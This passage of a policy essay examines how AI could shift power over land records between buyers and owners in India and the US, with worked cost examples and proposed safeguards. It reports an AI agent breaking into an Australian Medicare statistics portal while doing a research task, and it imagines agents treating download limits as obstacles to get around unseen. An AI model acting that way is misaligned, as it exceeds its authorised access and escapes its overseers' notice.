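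An agent may also do things nobody asked for. In June 2026, OpenAI's research team asked one of its agents to research public spending on medicines (Coker 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). While trying different ways to get the information, the agent broke into a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached non-public files. Investigators have found no evidence that it saw personal data.

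OpenAI learned of the breach in August while reviewing its models' misbehaviour. It told the Australian government on 10 September in an email to a general mailbox. The company later apologized and said it would set up an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

The portal held statistics, and there is no indication that the agent changed anything, so the case is very different from the theft of a plot. But an agent compiling the mortgages on 500 plots could run into a download limit and treat it as another obstacle to get around, and the person who gave the instruction might never know. In Telangana, by contrast, police suspect people of deliberately using someone else's login to change a name. An agent with such a login could alter thousands of entries very quickly, though a thief who wants one valuable plot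 has good reason to change only that one.

### Whether owners can keep up

A chatbot on a phone can supply much of the translation and expert help that Gurstein thought poorer users needed. An heir could photograph an old deed, ask in Kannada what it means, and get a draft of the application to put the land in her name. She could ask the same question five times without paying for another appointment or feeling embarrassed. A large developer gains less because it already has a lawyer.

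In Subramanian and Kumar's experiment in northern Karnataka, most of the households that got yearly visits changed their land records, which suggests that such help could be valuable. If the explanation made the difference, AI could provide something similar at a tiny fraction of the cost. But those farmers also had to pay substantial fees and duty, and digital training in Bihar didn't make villagers more likely to use the internet for land matters. Some people may need a helper to visit them in person before they act, even if they have an app on their phone.

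The opposing argument is that once everyone can read the records, the advantage goes to whoever has what AI can't supply. A buyer with cash can close the deal this week, and a developer can afford to lose in one court and appeal to the next. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice (2026) reports that India's courts had a backlog of over 50 million cases in March, which judges would need more than 300 years to clear at the current pace. If AI makes it easy to file a lawsuit and the number of judges stays the same, the backlog will grow, and being able to wait will become a bigger advantage. Courts could also use AI to work faster, but Indian courts have so far used it mostly for routine tasks such as translation and transcription.

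Goutham Venki could have used AI to find his great-grandfather's land and draft much of his lawsuit, but he would still have needed money to bribe officials and fight the developer's appeal.

Sellers in the United States face the same problem even where a remedy exists. When 72-year-old Doris Nelson tried to get out of a contract to sell her Philadelphia home, AARP reports, the wholesaler's lawyer threatened to sue. Her daughter called a legal aid group, which cited a 2020 city law on wholesaling, and the company cancelled the contract. A chatbot could have told Nelson about the law, but a letter from lawyers who might go to court was probably more persuasive.

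### The 2,000 plots with free advice

Much depends on why an owner sells cheaply. In the earlier invented example, a buyer paid Rs 15 to check each of 2,000 plots and gained Rs 40,000 from each of twenty owners.

Suppose that a full reading of the deeds and court files would reveal 60 such owners, including heirs with muddled papers whose trouble doesn't show up in the RTC. A lawyer charges Rs 1,500 to read each file. Checking every plot would cost Rs 3,030,000 and bring in Rs 2,400,000, so the buyer keeps using the simple screen. If AI can read the files for almost nothing, his profit from checking every plot is Rs 2,370,000.

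The owners can use AI too. Suppose half of the 60 would have sold cheaply because they overestimated the problem with their title or didn't know what the land was worth. AI corrects these mistakes, so they refuse the offer. The other 30 already know the price is bad, but they sell anyway because they need cash for hospital care or can't afford to fight a relative in court.

| How the buyer checks the plots | Owners who sell cheaply | Buyer's gain after search costs |
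|---|---|---|
| Simple screen of online records | 20 | Rs 770,000 |
| Lawyer reads every file | 60 | −Rs 630,000 |
| AI reads every file, owners have no advice | 60 | Rs 2,370,000 |
| AI reads every file, owners have AI advice | 30 | Rs 1,170,000 |

So the buyer can do better than before AI even when the advice is free to both sides and saves half of his targets. He does worse only if it saves more than 40 of the 60. Whether it does depends on how many owners lack information and how many lack money, which researchers could find out by asking recent sellers.

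Free advice also saves other owners money. If one in five of the 2,000 would have paid a lawyer Rs 1,500 to explain their papers, they save Rs 600,000 in total. That is more than the extra Rs 400,000 that sellers lose compared with the simple screen, so owners as a group are better off, although more of them lose a large sum.

Competition could help the remaining 30. AI cuts the fixed costs that led Slee to expect only a few large winners, so a local broker might now be able to search as widely as a national company. If many buyers find the same owner, they have to outbid one another. But bidding takes money, and the number of people who can read a title may grow much faster than the number who can pay for a field within days.

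### Where land records are a poor guide

Bhoomi took the business of selling copies of land records away from village accountants, but AI doesn't automatically remove any middlemen. If a few companies hold the linked records and charge for answers, they may become the new gatekeepers, although competition should keep their prices well below what people used to pay in bribes.

A printout from a Bhoomi kiosk matches the database even when the database is wrong. An AI summary can misstate an accurate record, just as the Stanford model misclassified a ban on discrimination as discrimination. Such an error could harm an owner, and improving the register would not have prevented it.

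Land records are unusual among government data because only one person can have a given field. By contrast, finding a new enzyme system in Anthropic's search didn't take it away from anybody. When tax offices or welfare agencies use AI, the more likely harm is a wrong bill or a refused payment, which can happen without a rival who wants the same thing. The history of land records is therefore a better guide to data about houses, debts and inheritances than to health statistics.

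The effects of AI will also be harder to study than those of a staggered roll-out like the one in Pakistan's Punjab, because a chatbot becomes available everywhere on the same day, to both buyers and owners. Title checks that work only in some states, or government tools that start in a few offices, may offer the best comparisons.

American experience with wholesalers also applies only partly to India. A model that finds homeowners who are behind on their mortgages has less data to use in a village where people owe money to a trader and nobody has recorded the debt.

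### What safeguards would stop

A state could limit how many records anyone can download. The county portals that the Stanford team used for extra training data allowed only 50 records at a time, but the team still collected more than 10,000. An agent that took a minute per batch of 50 could fetch the roughly two million deeds behind Santa Clara's 5.2 million pages in about four weeks. A cap on batch size would therefore slow bulk collection but not prevent it. A daily limit for each verified person would work better, unless a firm paid hundreds of people to let it use their identities.

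Charging heavy users more would face a similar problem. In the original example, a charge above Rs 400 per record made screening unprofitable. If AI finds three times as many bargains, the state would have to charge more than Rs 1,200, or more than Rs 600 if advice saves half the owners.

Such limits would also hinder anyone looking for patterns of fraud, and they would have stopped the covenant search if the county hadn't signed an agreement. Firms that already have copies of millions of records would be less affected than a new competitor or a charity that wanted to check titles for poor families. Licensing researchers and legal aid groups to search in bulk would reduce these problems, though officials might refuse a licence to a group that was investigating them.

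Notifying owners of changes would do more to protect against theft. An Indian parliamentary committee recommended in August 2026 that states text landowners whenever someone requests a transaction or mutation, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary*. The People's Archive of Rural India's *In the land of Birsa Munda's rebellion, a new dispossession* reports that the government digitized land records in Jharkhand without notifying farmers, and that hundreds of them, from Adivasi (indigenous) communities, found their holdings had shrunk on paper.

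A message warning an owner about a change to her record helps most if the change has to wait until she has had time to object. The message also has to reach her, and registers often lack phone numbers or still list owners who have died. A thief with a login could replace the phone number first, so the state should send a warning to the old number too. These messages still don't reach tenants or heirs who aren't listed in the register.

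States could also tell owners when somebody looks up their plot. This might work in a village where two people a year look up a given plot. If ten companies each ran a monthly AI search of every plot, an owner would get 120 messages a year and would soon stop reading them.

Logs let people investigate afterwards, unless someone deletes them, as reportedly happened with some logins in Telangana. AI makes logs much cheaper to check. At the Stanford team's cost per page, a model could read a one-page entry for each of Dharani's 3.5 million transactions for less than $200. It might find changes made at night or a login that suddenly approved plots in another district. The log would still identify the account rather than the person using it. An AI agent's log should also record which company ran the agent and what instruction it received. Even a complete log wouldn't have prevented the Medicare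 breach, which went unnoticed for about two months because nobody was watching the agent at the time.

The right to appeal matters most when a government acts on what AI has found. An owner flagged for unpaid tax or excess acreage should be able to see the records behind the flag and keep receiving her payments until an official has reviewed her evidence. AI can help her write the appeal, but if it helps everyone, officials will receive many more appeals. The district collectors who handled corrections in Telangana would have struggled even without AI-written appeals. Governments that use AI to find more cases will need to hire more people to decide them.

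Data limits, alerts, logs and appeals do little for an owner who agrees to a bad price. AARP is asking American states to license wholesalers, require an appraisal before a sale to one, and give sellers a right to cancel. A few days to cancel would also let the seller get free advice by showing the contract to a chatbot or a relative before it became final. An owner who needs the money for a hospital bill would probably sell anyway, unless someone offered her a loan.
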